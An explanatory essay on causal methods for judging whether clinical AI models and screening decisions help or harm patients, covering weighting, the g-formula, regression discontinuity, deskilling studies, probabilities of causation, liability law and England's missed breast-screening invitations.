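Before weighting, AI seemed to cause about 6 extra recalls per 1,000 women, but after weighting there was almost no difference. Since the AI group had the easier mammograms, its high recall rate presumably came from radiologists who recall many women and also liked using AI. After weighting, cancer detection was 17.6 per cent higher with AI (95 per cent interval 5.7 to 30.8).

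This increase is probably real, because the randomised MASAI trial also found more cancers with AI. The size of the increase is uncertain. Mammograms either had the tag or did not, and those without it ranged from slightly unclear to very suspicious. If radiologists moved the most suspicious ones to their usual software, the study understates the benefit of AI. A trial would have assigned the viewer before anyone saw the tag or the images.

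Ductal carcinoma in situ, which hasn't spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so, accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance. The minimum follow-up was 200 days, too short to count interval cancers or deaths. Vara, which makes the software, employs some of the researchers.

Eisemann and colleagues report that 204 women had cancers diagnosed after the software warned a radiologist who had seen nothing suspicious. They say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have noticed some of them.

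### Decisions that repeat

Patients return for repeat screening, and each treatment decision affects the next. Treating a patient this year may improve her scan next year, which lowers her next risk score and makes further treatment less likely. To estimate the effect of a whole series of decisions, an investigator can't just adjust for how ill the patient was each time, because earlier treatment may have changed how ill she was.

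Suppose 1,000 patients with a lung disease can get a drug at each of two visits, a year apart. For simplicity, a random half get it at the first visit. By the second visit, 20 per cent of the treated patients and 60 per cent of the untreated have become worse. Doctors then treat 80 per cent of the patients who are worse and 20 per cent of those who are stable. Among the patients who are worse, 30 per cent die if treated then and 50 per cent if not. Among the stable patients, the figures are 5 and 10 per cent.

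In the raw data, 17.5 per cent of the patients treated at both visits die, compared with 20.9 per cent of those never treated. The drug seems to do little because doctors gave the second treatment more often to patients who were doing badly. Standardising for condition at the second visit, as with the referrals, changes the death rates to 15 and 26 per cent. These figures are still wrong because the first treatment works by keeping patients from getting worse, and comparing patients who are equally ill at the second visit removes that benefit.

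The g-formula avoids the problem by working forwards in time. It uses the share of patients who would get worse under each plan, and then the death rate that would follow:

risk under a plan = Σ P(condition at visit 2 | first treatment) × P(death | first treatment, condition, second treatment)

Always treating: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

Never treating: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

The drug prevents 24 deaths per 100 patients, while the raw comparison suggested 3 or 4. Inverse probability weighting also works if the investigator multiplies the probabilities of the treatment each patient received at the two visits. A patient who was treated at both visits and got worse had a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of that sequence of treatments, so she counts as 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 patients.

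| | Patients | Deaths | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always treated, got worse | 80 | 24 | 2.5 | 200 | 60 |
| Always treated, stable | 80 | 4 | 10 | 800 | 40 |
| Never treated, got worse | 60 | 30 | 10 | 600 | 300 |
| Never treated, stable | 160 | 16 | 2.5 | 400 | 40 |

The weighted deaths are again 100 and 340 per 1,000. However, the second row has only four deaths, and a fifth death would raise the estimate for always treating from 10 to 11 per cent. Over ten yearly scans, the weights can become very large because few patients follow exactly the same plan every year.

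The g-formula requires a good description of how the disease develops, while weighting requires a good description of how doctors decide. Doing both is worthwhile because a large disagreement between their estimates means that at least one description is wrong. If a model's scores influenced the doctors, a decision log makes it much easier to describe correctly how they decided.

### When a cut-off decides

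These methods need similar patients who got different decisions. Such patients usually exist because doctors are inconsistent, but a clinic that strictly follows an algorithm may not have any. If it refers everyone with a predicted risk of 5 per cent or more, a patient at 8 per cent has zero probability of going without a referral, and weighting by the inverse of that probability would mean dividing by zero. The investigator knows exactly why each patient was referred but has no unreferred patients with the same score for comparison.

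In this invented example, the investigator groups patients by predicted risk. She can still compare patients just above the referral cut-off with patients just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. Someone at 5.1 per cent is hardly more ill than someone at 4.9 per cent, but only the first gets a referral.

| Predicted risk | Referred | Deaths per 1,000 in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4% | No | 80 |
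| 4 to 5% | No | 90 |
| 5 to 6% | Yes | 80 |
| 6 to 7% | Yes | 90 |

Deaths rise by 10 per 1,000 with each point of predicted risk, so the third row should have about 100 without referral. There were 80, which suggests that referral prevented 20 deaths per 1,000 patients near the cut-off. Comparing only the two middle rows would give an estimate of just 10.

The method suits opaque models because it needs only the score and the cut-off, not how the network calculated the score. It also works when doctors sometimes ignore the advice. If they refer 20 per cent of patients just below the cut-off and 70 per cent just above, crossing it changes the decision for half the patients. A fall of 20 deaths per 1,000 at the cut-off would then mean a fall of 40 per 1,000 among the patients whose referral depended on it.

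But something else may also change at 5 per cent. The clinic might send everyone above the cut-off to a stop-smoking course, and any fall in deaths could be due to the course. Staff might also rescan patients they are worried about until the score is high enough, which would leave suspiciously many patients just above the cut-off. The sample has to be large too. By the usual formula, detecting a fall from 100 to 80 deaths per 1,000 takes about 3,200 patients on each side, and estimating the trend as well takes more. Finally, the result applies only near the cut-off, so it can't show how much referral helps someone with a predicted risk of 40 per cent.

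### Hospitals that start at different times

Hospitals that don't have a model yet can serve as a comparison group even if nobody chose the order at random. Suppose one hospital starts using a model and another does not. Over the same two years, deaths fall from 50 to 42 per 1,000 patients at the first hospital and from 60 to 56 at the second. Better drugs or milder winters may explain the fall of 4 at the second hospital. If they had the same effect at the first, where deaths fell by 8, the model accounts for the other 4.

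Comparing a hospital that adopted the model with one that had not assumes that deaths would have fallen equally at both without it. The investigator can check whether deaths at the two hospitals moved together in earlier years, but hospitals that adopt new software first may also be quicker to improve other things. With a slow disease, the second hospital will probably also have the model long before anyone knows the ten-year outcomes, which shrinks the difference between the two.

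Without a comparison hospital, a before-and-after study is hard to interpret. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether doctors get worse at finding adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, after getting used to AI help. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then did colonoscopies with or without it depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) before and 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5).

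The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a loss of skill within three months would be alarming. But Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have caused the fall in adenoma detection. The new patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but didn't know why 37 per cent of the patients had a colonoscopy.

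Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that Budzyń and colleagues did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have affected detection considerably. They themselves mention regression to the mean. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, as expected if their earlier results were partly luck.

The results with AI switched on also give reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those colonoscopies, below the earlier 28.4 per cent, although AI raised detection in many randomised trials. Something may therefore have lowered detection whether or not doctors had AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead favour the explanation that trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors performing the control procedures had already become less careful from using it. Data from a similar Polish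 centre without AI would have helped to test these explanations, because the suspension of screening would have affected that centre too.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only this study with direct evidence about deskilling. A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no sign of deskilling. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of patients before the AI period and 27.2 per cent after it.

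This is only weakly reassuring, because the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The two studies also measured different things, since the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Deskilling is a plausible risk that nobody has yet measured well, and because of it, patients treated without AI after a hospital has introduced it may not get the same care as before.

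### Outcomes that the decision cannot affect

An investigator can look for confounding that remains after adjustment by repeating the analysis with an outcome that the decision couldn't have changed. Epidemiologists call such an outcome a negative control. Suppose referred patients have 30 per cent fewer deaths from lung cancer than similar patients without a referral, but also 20 per cent fewer deaths in road accidents. Since seeing a lung specialist doesn't prevent road accidents, the referred patients were probably more careful in ways that the records don't show, and this could explain part of the difference in cancer deaths too.

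The same idea works with the other designs. If the cut-off is 5 per cent, the investigator can look for a jump in deaths at 3 per cent, where no decision changes. If hospitals started using the model at different times, she can pretend that each started two years earlier and check whether the model seems to help before it was in use. If a hospital first ran the model silently, she can analyse those months as though doctors had seen the scores. Any apparent effect in these tests must come from chance or a fault in the method.

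A negative control that shows no difference is weaker evidence than one that does. How fast a tumour grows affects deaths from cancer but not from road accidents, so a test using road accidents would not reveal that confounder. There may also be too few events to detect a difference. In a related test on PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues replaced the AI with a placebo and checked whether their method would wrongly find an effect. The estimated effect on cancer detection was 0.8 per cent, and they concluded that no confounding remained. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9 to 11.6 per cent, so the test can't exclude an error of 10 per cent, which is more than half of the benefit they reported.

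### Working backwards from a harm

Sometimes doctors notice a harm before they know which decision led to it. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston investigated a vaginal cancer that doctors had hardly ever seen in young women. They compared each of eight patients with four healthy women born in the same hospital at about the same time. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken diethylstilbestrol during the pregnancy, and none of the other 32 mothers had.

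Chance is a very poor explanation for this. In seven of the eight sets of five mothers, exactly one had taken the hormone. If the hormone had nothing to do with the cancer, the probability that the mother who took it would be the patient's in all seven sets is (1/5)⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. Confounding is also unlikely, because some other cause would have to be linked to both the hormone and the cancer almost as closely as they are linked to each other.

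Eight patients were enough because the cancer was so rare without the hormone. A handful of cases in one city was already unusual, and nearly all had the same cause. Starting from the patients also saved a great deal of work. Later estimates put an exposed daughter's risk of this cancer at roughly one in a thousand, so a study that followed 1,000 exposed daughters from birth might have found a single case after twenty years.

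Suppose that half of a health service's patients get scores from a faulty version of a lung cancer model, which raises their risk of dying from the disease by 5 per cent. About 51.2 per cent of the people who die of lung cancer will have had the faulty version, compared with 50 per cent of everyone else. If there were only eight deaths, we would expect about four among the patients scored by each version, whether or not the fault existed. Detecting the difference reliably would take around 26,000 deaths and as many controls, and even then a slight difference in smoking between the two groups of patients could explain it.

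## Deciding whether a past decision harmed one patient

Suppose a study shows that the faulty lung cancer model raised deaths by 5 per cent, so that 105 patients died where 100 would have died with the sound version. The family of one of the 105 will want to know whether the fault killed her. They can't learn this from the study, because it compared groups, and there may be nothing in her records to distinguish her from the patients who would have died anyway.

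The family's question is about the probability of necessity, or PN. This is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the decision, given that both occurred. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how much data can reveal about it. Let p₁ be the share of patients harmed among those exposed to the decision and p₀ the share among those not exposed. If there is no confounding,

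max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

If 30 per cent of exposed patients and 20 per cent of the others suffer harm, the probability lies between one third (10/30) and one (30/30).

The range is wide because very different populations can produce the same two percentages. Here are two invented populations of 100 patients each. The decision is to send a patient home without a biopsy, and the harm is death within ten years.

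| What would happen to the patient | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Dies either way | 20 | 0 |
| Dies only if sent home | 10 | 30 |
| Dies only if she has the biopsy | 0 | 20 |
| Survives either way | 70 | 50 |
| Deaths if all are sent home | 30 | 30 |
| Deaths if all have the biopsy | 20 | 20 |
| Probability of necessity | 10/30 | 30/30 |

Even a randomised trial with a million patients couldn't distinguish these populations, since nobody can both have the biopsy and go without it. We can distinguish them using medical knowledge, because in the second population biopsies, or the treatment that follows them, kill one patient in five. If they kill at most 1 in 100, then at most 11 of the 30 deaths were due to going home, and the probability of necessity is between 33 and 37 per cent. It can exceed 50 per cent only if they kill more than 1 in 20.

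If the decision never protects anyone, PN equals the lower bound. Tian and Pearl complain that epidemiologists often report this number as the share of cases due to an exposure without stating that this interpretation assumes the exposure never protects anyone and there is no confounding.

### Narrowing the range for one patient

The percentages for all patients may be a poor guide to a particular one. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, uses patients' other measurements to narrow the bounds. In an invented example, half of the patients have large nodules, and 55 per cent of them die if sent home and 25 per cent if they have a biopsy. Among patients with small nodules, 5 per cent die if sent home and 15 per cent if they have a biopsy. The averages are still 30 and 20 per cent, but for a patient with a large nodule who was sent home and died, the lower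 bound on the probability that the decision caused the death is 30/55, or about 55 per cent.

This gives both sides in a lawsuit a reason to look for the subgroup that suits them. The patient's lawyers will point to the size of her nodule, and the hospital's lawyers to her age. An expert should choose the characteristics on medical grounds before seeing the results, and say how many patients each percentage comes from. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes another way to tighten the bounds, by using whatever is already known about how the variables affect one another.

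Combining trial data with ordinary records can sometimes settle whether a treatment harmed a particular patient. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a Mr A, who chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 16 per 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 per 1,000 without it, and the manufacturer argues that this small difference clears the drug. On the trial figures alone, the probability that the drug caused his death is at least 12.5 per cent. But among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. Combining the two sets of figures raises the lower bound to 100 per cent.

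Of these 2,000 people, 30 died. According to the trial, 28 would have died if nobody had taken the drug. Since 28 non-users died, none of the users would have died without the drug, so the probability that it killed Mr A is 100 per cent.

Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers. The result is also extremely sensitive to small changes in the data. If one more of the 1,000 patients in the trial's control group had died, the expected deaths without the drug would have been 30, and the bounds would have run from zero to one. The method could be useful to a hospital that first randomised the use of a model and then let doctors choose whether to use it, but only with very large numbers of patients.

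Records of ordinary use don't help an investigator who can neither adjust for confounding nor combine them with a trial. Tian and Pearl show that such records alone are compatible with any probability of necessity.

### Twice the risk

Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct more probably than not caused the harm. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often turned this into a rule about relative risk (RR), which is p₁ divided by p₀. The lower bound on PN is 1 − 1/RR, so PN must be above a half when an exposure more than doubles the risk.

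A patient can fail the relative-risk test even if the decision probably harmed her. With risks of 30 and 20 per cent, the relative risk is 1.5 and she fails, although the true probability that the decision harmed her could be anywhere from a third to one. Tian and Pearl call the test a conservative reading of "more probable than not". A court can reasonably say that she hasn't proved her case, since she has the burden of proof, but it shouldn't conclude that the decision probably didn't harm her.

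The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object to the rule more strongly. Tian and Pearl cite their work for the point that the probability of causation depends on how an exposure produces harm, which can't be learned from the rates alone. For example, suppose that 40 of 100 patients sent home die of lung cancer within ten years. With a biopsy, the same 40 would still have died within ten years, but 30 of them would have lived three years longer. The relative risk over ten years is 1, so these patients get nothing under the rule, even though 30 of them lost three years of life because of the decision.

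Comparing the groups year by year would reveal some of this harm, but it would still give only a minimum. If the decision moves one death from the fifth year to the fourth and another from the fourth to the third, the number of deaths in the fourth year doesn't change. An expert who reports a relative risk to a court should therefore state the period it covers and whether the claim is that the patient died or that she died sooner.

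### Paying for a lost chance

Some courts avoid the all-or-nothing test by treating the lost chance of a better outcome as the injury. If a missed diagnosis cut a patient's chance of survival from 40 to 25 per cent, she gets nothing under the usual test because she would probably have died anyway. Under the lost-chance approach, she could get 15 per cent of the damages for a death.

The strongest argument for this is its effect over many cases. The figures in the table are again invented. Each row has 100 patients exposed to the decision, which is assumed to be negligent in every case and never to have protected anyone. The last column shows the result of paying each bereaved family a share equal to the probability of necessity.

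| Deaths with the decision | Deaths without it | Deaths it caused | Full payments under the doubled-risk rule | Total paid under proportional compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 30 |

Under the doubled-risk rule, a hospital that kills 10 patients pays nothing, while one that kills 30 pays for 50 deaths, including 20 that would have happened anyway. Proportional payment makes the total correct, which gives hospitals a better reason to prevent harm. But nearly every individual payment is wrong, because families whose relative would have died anyway get something and the others get too little.

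It also works badly when the effect is small. For the faulty model that raised deaths by 5 per cent, each family would receive about 5 per cent of full damages, and legal costs could easily exceed that. A compensation fund that paid every affected family without a trial would make more sense.

English courts have generally refused to compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, while many American states allow some version of this claim. Whether a patient is compensated may therefore depend more on where she lives than on the evidence.

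### Rerunning the model

When a learned model contributed to the decision and the hospital kept both the model and the scan, investigators can run the model on the scan again. This lets them answer one counterfactual question with much more confidence than the others.

In an invented case, a model estimated a patient's risk of lung cancer at 2 per cent, the radiologist sent her home, and she died. The clinic recommends biopsies at 5 per cent. Investigators rerun the stored model on the stored input and get 2 per cent again, which confirms that they have the right version. They then find that the hospital's software sent the scan's slices to the model in the wrong order. With the order corrected, the score is 8 per cent, so the error kept her below the threshold for a biopsy.

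A rerun cannot show what the radiologist would have done if she had seen a score of 8 per cent. She may sincerely say that she would have ordered a biopsy, but she now knows the patient had cancer, and she may want to blame the software. Suppose that, for scans like this one, radiologists order a biopsy 10 per cent of the time when they see a score of 2 per cent and 60 per cent of the time when they see 8 per cent. Tian and Pearl also give bounds for the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that something would have happened under a different exposure, given that it did not happen under the actual one. Here the lower bound is (60 − 10)/90 and the upper bound is 60/90, so the chance that she would have ordered a biopsy is between 56 and 67 per cent.

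The biopsy might not have saved the patient either. If 50 per cent of such patients die without one and 30 per cent with one, and biopsies never kill, there is a 40 per cent chance that it would have saved her. Multiplying this by the chance that the radiologist would have reacted to a high score gives a 22 to 27 per cent chance that the error caused her death, even though the error is certain. This assumes that the two chances are independent. If radiologists are more likely to react to a high score when the tumour is treatable, the true figure is higher.

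An inquiry could get better evidence on the first question by showing the old scan to other radiologists who don't know the outcome, giving a random half of them the wrong score and the rest the right one. This would show what radiologists typically do, but this one might have acted differently.

### Who was responsible

The other people and organisations involved raise similar questions, and each time the records can answer only some of them.

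| | What records and reruns can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The score, and how it changes when someone corrects the input | The score it would have given after better training |
| Clinician | Whether she opened the score, and what she ordered | What she would have ordered after a different score |
| Hospital | Whether it tested the model on its own patients, and what threshold it set | Whether a test would have found this fault in time |
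| Developer | Which faults it knew about when it sold the model | Whether a warning would have changed what the hospital did |

These probabilities can't be turned into shares of the blame, because they need not add up to 100 per cent. If a correct score, a proper test of the installation or a more careful look at the scan would each have saved the patient, then all three failures were necessary for the death, and the probability of necessity is 100 per cent for each. In other cases it is zero for every failure. If the score was wrong and the radiologist sent the patient home without opening it, correcting the score alone would have changed nothing. If she would have followed the score had she opened it, correcting her behaviour alone would have changed nothing either.

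Dividing the blame therefore requires a standard for what each party should have done. Habli and colleagues start from the view, held by many philosophers, that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they had control over it and understood its likely consequences well enough. A person who lost control through recklessness, or was ignorant through negligence, is not excused.

They apply these conditions to AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. It uses 48 items from the patient's record to give advice for four hours at a time. A doctor makes the final decision, but she can't change how the system reached its advice and may not be able to find out how it did so. The system also lacks information that she has. Electronic records don't capture all the ways patients lose fluid, so it might recommend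 more fluid for someone who is visibly waterlogged.

A doctor who followed that recommendation would deserve much of the blame, because she could see that it was wrong. She would deserve much less for following a lung cancer score that was wrong because of the order of the slices. Habli and colleagues want developers and safety engineers to share accountability, but they conclude that nobody involved robustly meets the traditional conditions for being accountable for such a system's decisions. That conclusion is plausible for the model's internal calculation but less convincing for people's choices about how to use the model. A hospital that uses a model on children when the developer tested it only in adults has full control over that choice and can easily know the risk.

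### Liability law

Habli and colleagues leave law aside. A person can be morally responsible without being legally liable, or the reverse. Broadly, an injured patient can sue a doctor or hospital for negligence, or the manufacturer for selling a defective product. For a negligence claim, she has to show that someone fell below the expected standard of care. A product claim often doesn't require proof of carelessness, but she still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, which is difficult when the product is an opaque model.

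The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive partly for this reason. The new version explicitly covers software. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient has shown that it is likely, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. A patient whose relative risk is well below 2 might still struggle, because she has to show that the link is likely before a court can presume it.

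The directive also extends the final deadline for claims over injuries that are slow to appear, which matters a great deal for screening. But that deadline can fall after the ten years for which developers must keep their documents, and long after a hospital may have deleted its logs, so the evidence for a claim may no longer exist. The revised rules also won't help patients harmed by older models, because they apply only to products that reach the market after the rules take effect. EU countries have to write the directive into their own law, so anyone bringing a claim will need to check the national text and its dates.

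A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove negligence involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it. A patient who blames the way a hospital used a model that had no defect therefore relies on ordinary national law.

England has not adopted the revised directive. Its product liability statute dates from the 1980s and follows the earlier European directive. It is doubtful whether the statute covers software supplied on its own. Patients there mostly rely on negligence claims. In the United States, state law mainly governs liability, and states differ on software, lost chances and time limits. Some of those time limits can expire before a slow disease appears.

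### The missed breast-screening invitations

A failure in England's breast-screening programme shows how hard it can be to identify the people an error harmed, even with an estimate of how many there were. In May 2018 Jeremy Hunt, then Health Secretary, told Parliament that since 2009 an estimated 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 had not received their final screening invitation. He blamed a computer algorithm. The text of his statement on the website of the MP Richard Drax gives a best estimate of 135 to 270 women whose lives had been shortened, based on statistical modelling rather than reviews of patients. Cancer Research UK objected in *Breast screening error women need reassurance not misleading statistics* (2018) that people were already reporting the figure as a count of lives lost.

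Both numbers fell quickly. The table combines figures from the National Audit Office (2019), Digital Health's *Hunt reveals revised breast cancer IT scandal figures* (2018) and a ministerial statement on the website Parallel Parliament (2018).

| | Women thought to have missed an invitation | Lives thought to have been shortened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 450,000 | 135 to 270 |
| June 2018 | 174,000 | Fewer than 75 |
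| December 2018 | 122,000 | 0 to 34 |

The first count, 450,000 women, was crude. According to The BMJ, the programme should have sent 350,000 invitations a year to women in the older group and had fallen short by about 50,000 a year for nine years. The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) says that 450,000 was the highest possible number and included women who had died or moved. Officials later wrote to about 196,000 women, then found that 74,000 of them should not have been on the list.

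The Review's more important correction was about which invitations women should have received. Since the late 1980s the programme had invited women every three years by year of birth, so some had their last screening in the year they turned 68. In November 2013 a new specification required clinics to keep inviting women until they reached 71. Nobody seems to have intended a change of policy, and the software stayed the same. About 117,000 of the 122,000 women had received every invitation the system was designed to send, and had missed one only by the standard of the new specification. About 55,000 of them had been due for that invitation before the specification existed.

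Only around 5,000 women had clearly missed an invitation, mostly because staff made mistakes using two awkward computer systems or because clinics fell behind schedule. On the day the Review appeared, Public Health England's *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018) still described a system failure affecting over 120,000 women. The two bodies had the same records but disagreed about which alternative to compare them with.

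The estimate of harm per woman hardly changed. The upper end of the May range is 6 lives per 10,000 women. If the December estimate covers the roughly 67,000 women left after removing those 55,000, its upper end is about 5 per 10,000. Most of the fall in the total therefore seems to have come from deciding which women to count, and little from new knowledge about what screening does for them.

The algorithm that Hunt blamed was an ordinary program, not a learned model. It randomised groups of women for AgeX, a trial of screening at younger and older ages, and used their year of birth, as its designers intended. In March 2017 one clinic noticed that the program ignored the month and asked the supplier, Hitachi, to change it. Hitachi checked and replied that the program was working as set up. Rerunning it would have reproduced every missing invitation without revealing a fault, because the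 mismatch was between the software and the 2013 document. The Review blamed no single person, and none of the three organisations in charge could explain how that document had been approved.

A woman with breast cancer could not learn from any of this whether an earlier mammogram would have helped her. The Review quotes a 2012 assessment that inviting women to screening reduces breast cancer deaths by about 20 per cent. For a woman who died without ever being invited, the probability of necessity would therefore be at least 20 per cent. These women had missed at most the last in a series of invitations, at an age for which there is little evidence, so the figure for them is probably lower. A claim based on such averages would fail the doubled-risk test.

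The government promised individual reviews instead. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Independent Breast Screening Review recommendations* (2019) moved the start of the incident to 1 April 2014 and said that affected women with cancer, or their next of kin, could meet the doctor who had treated the cancer to discuss whether the missed screening had made a difference. Such a review can rule out harm for some women, for instance those whose cancer was diagnosed before the missed appointment was due. For the others, no mammogram was taken, so the doctor has to use the tumour's later size and type to estimate what one would have shown. The results of these reviews do not appear to have been published.
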